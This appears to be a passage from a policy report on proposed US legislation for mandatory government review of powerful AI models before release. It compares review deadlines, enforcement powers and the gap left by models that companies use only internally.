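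MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in November 2026. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

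The deadline protects companies from endless reviews, but it makes safety depend again on how fast the government works. The Institute for Security and Technology makes the same criticism of another federal testing plan. Under that plan, the government's testing centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the centre didn't finish testing in time. Kornbluh puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Gottheimer thinks private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

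Other proposals go further. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted their draft bill, which would also override state AI laws, to let the federal government block unsafe models. In November, three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency powers and leaves states free to adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

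By early December the federal system was still voluntary. In June Trump had ordered agencies to develop a framework under which companies could offer the government up to 30 days of early access to a model, but his order ruled out mandatory licensing or approval. In May, while the White House was still considering the plan, Hatheway (2026) had argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also objected to letting AI companies help design the review.

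Mandatory approval would still leave a large gap if it applied only to public releases. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* makes this criticism of a Senate bill on testing before deployment. MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, argues that companies should have to tell the government about a model before they train it or use it internally. For example, a review before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

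Suppose half of the hazard comes from models that companies use only internally. Even a perfect pre-release approval system could then remove at most half of the hazard, however quickly the regulator worked. The wait could also increase the other half, because a developer could use the new model to help build the next one during the review. A 60-day review lasts about half of a four-month doubling time.

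Some American proposals would reduce this gap. Kornbluh reports that under the SAFE AI Act, testers assigned by the government would check a model before broad internal use as well as before release. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could restrict a model's development and internal use, though the act would not require advance approval. To enforce either law, regulators would need to know what companies were doing with unreleased models.
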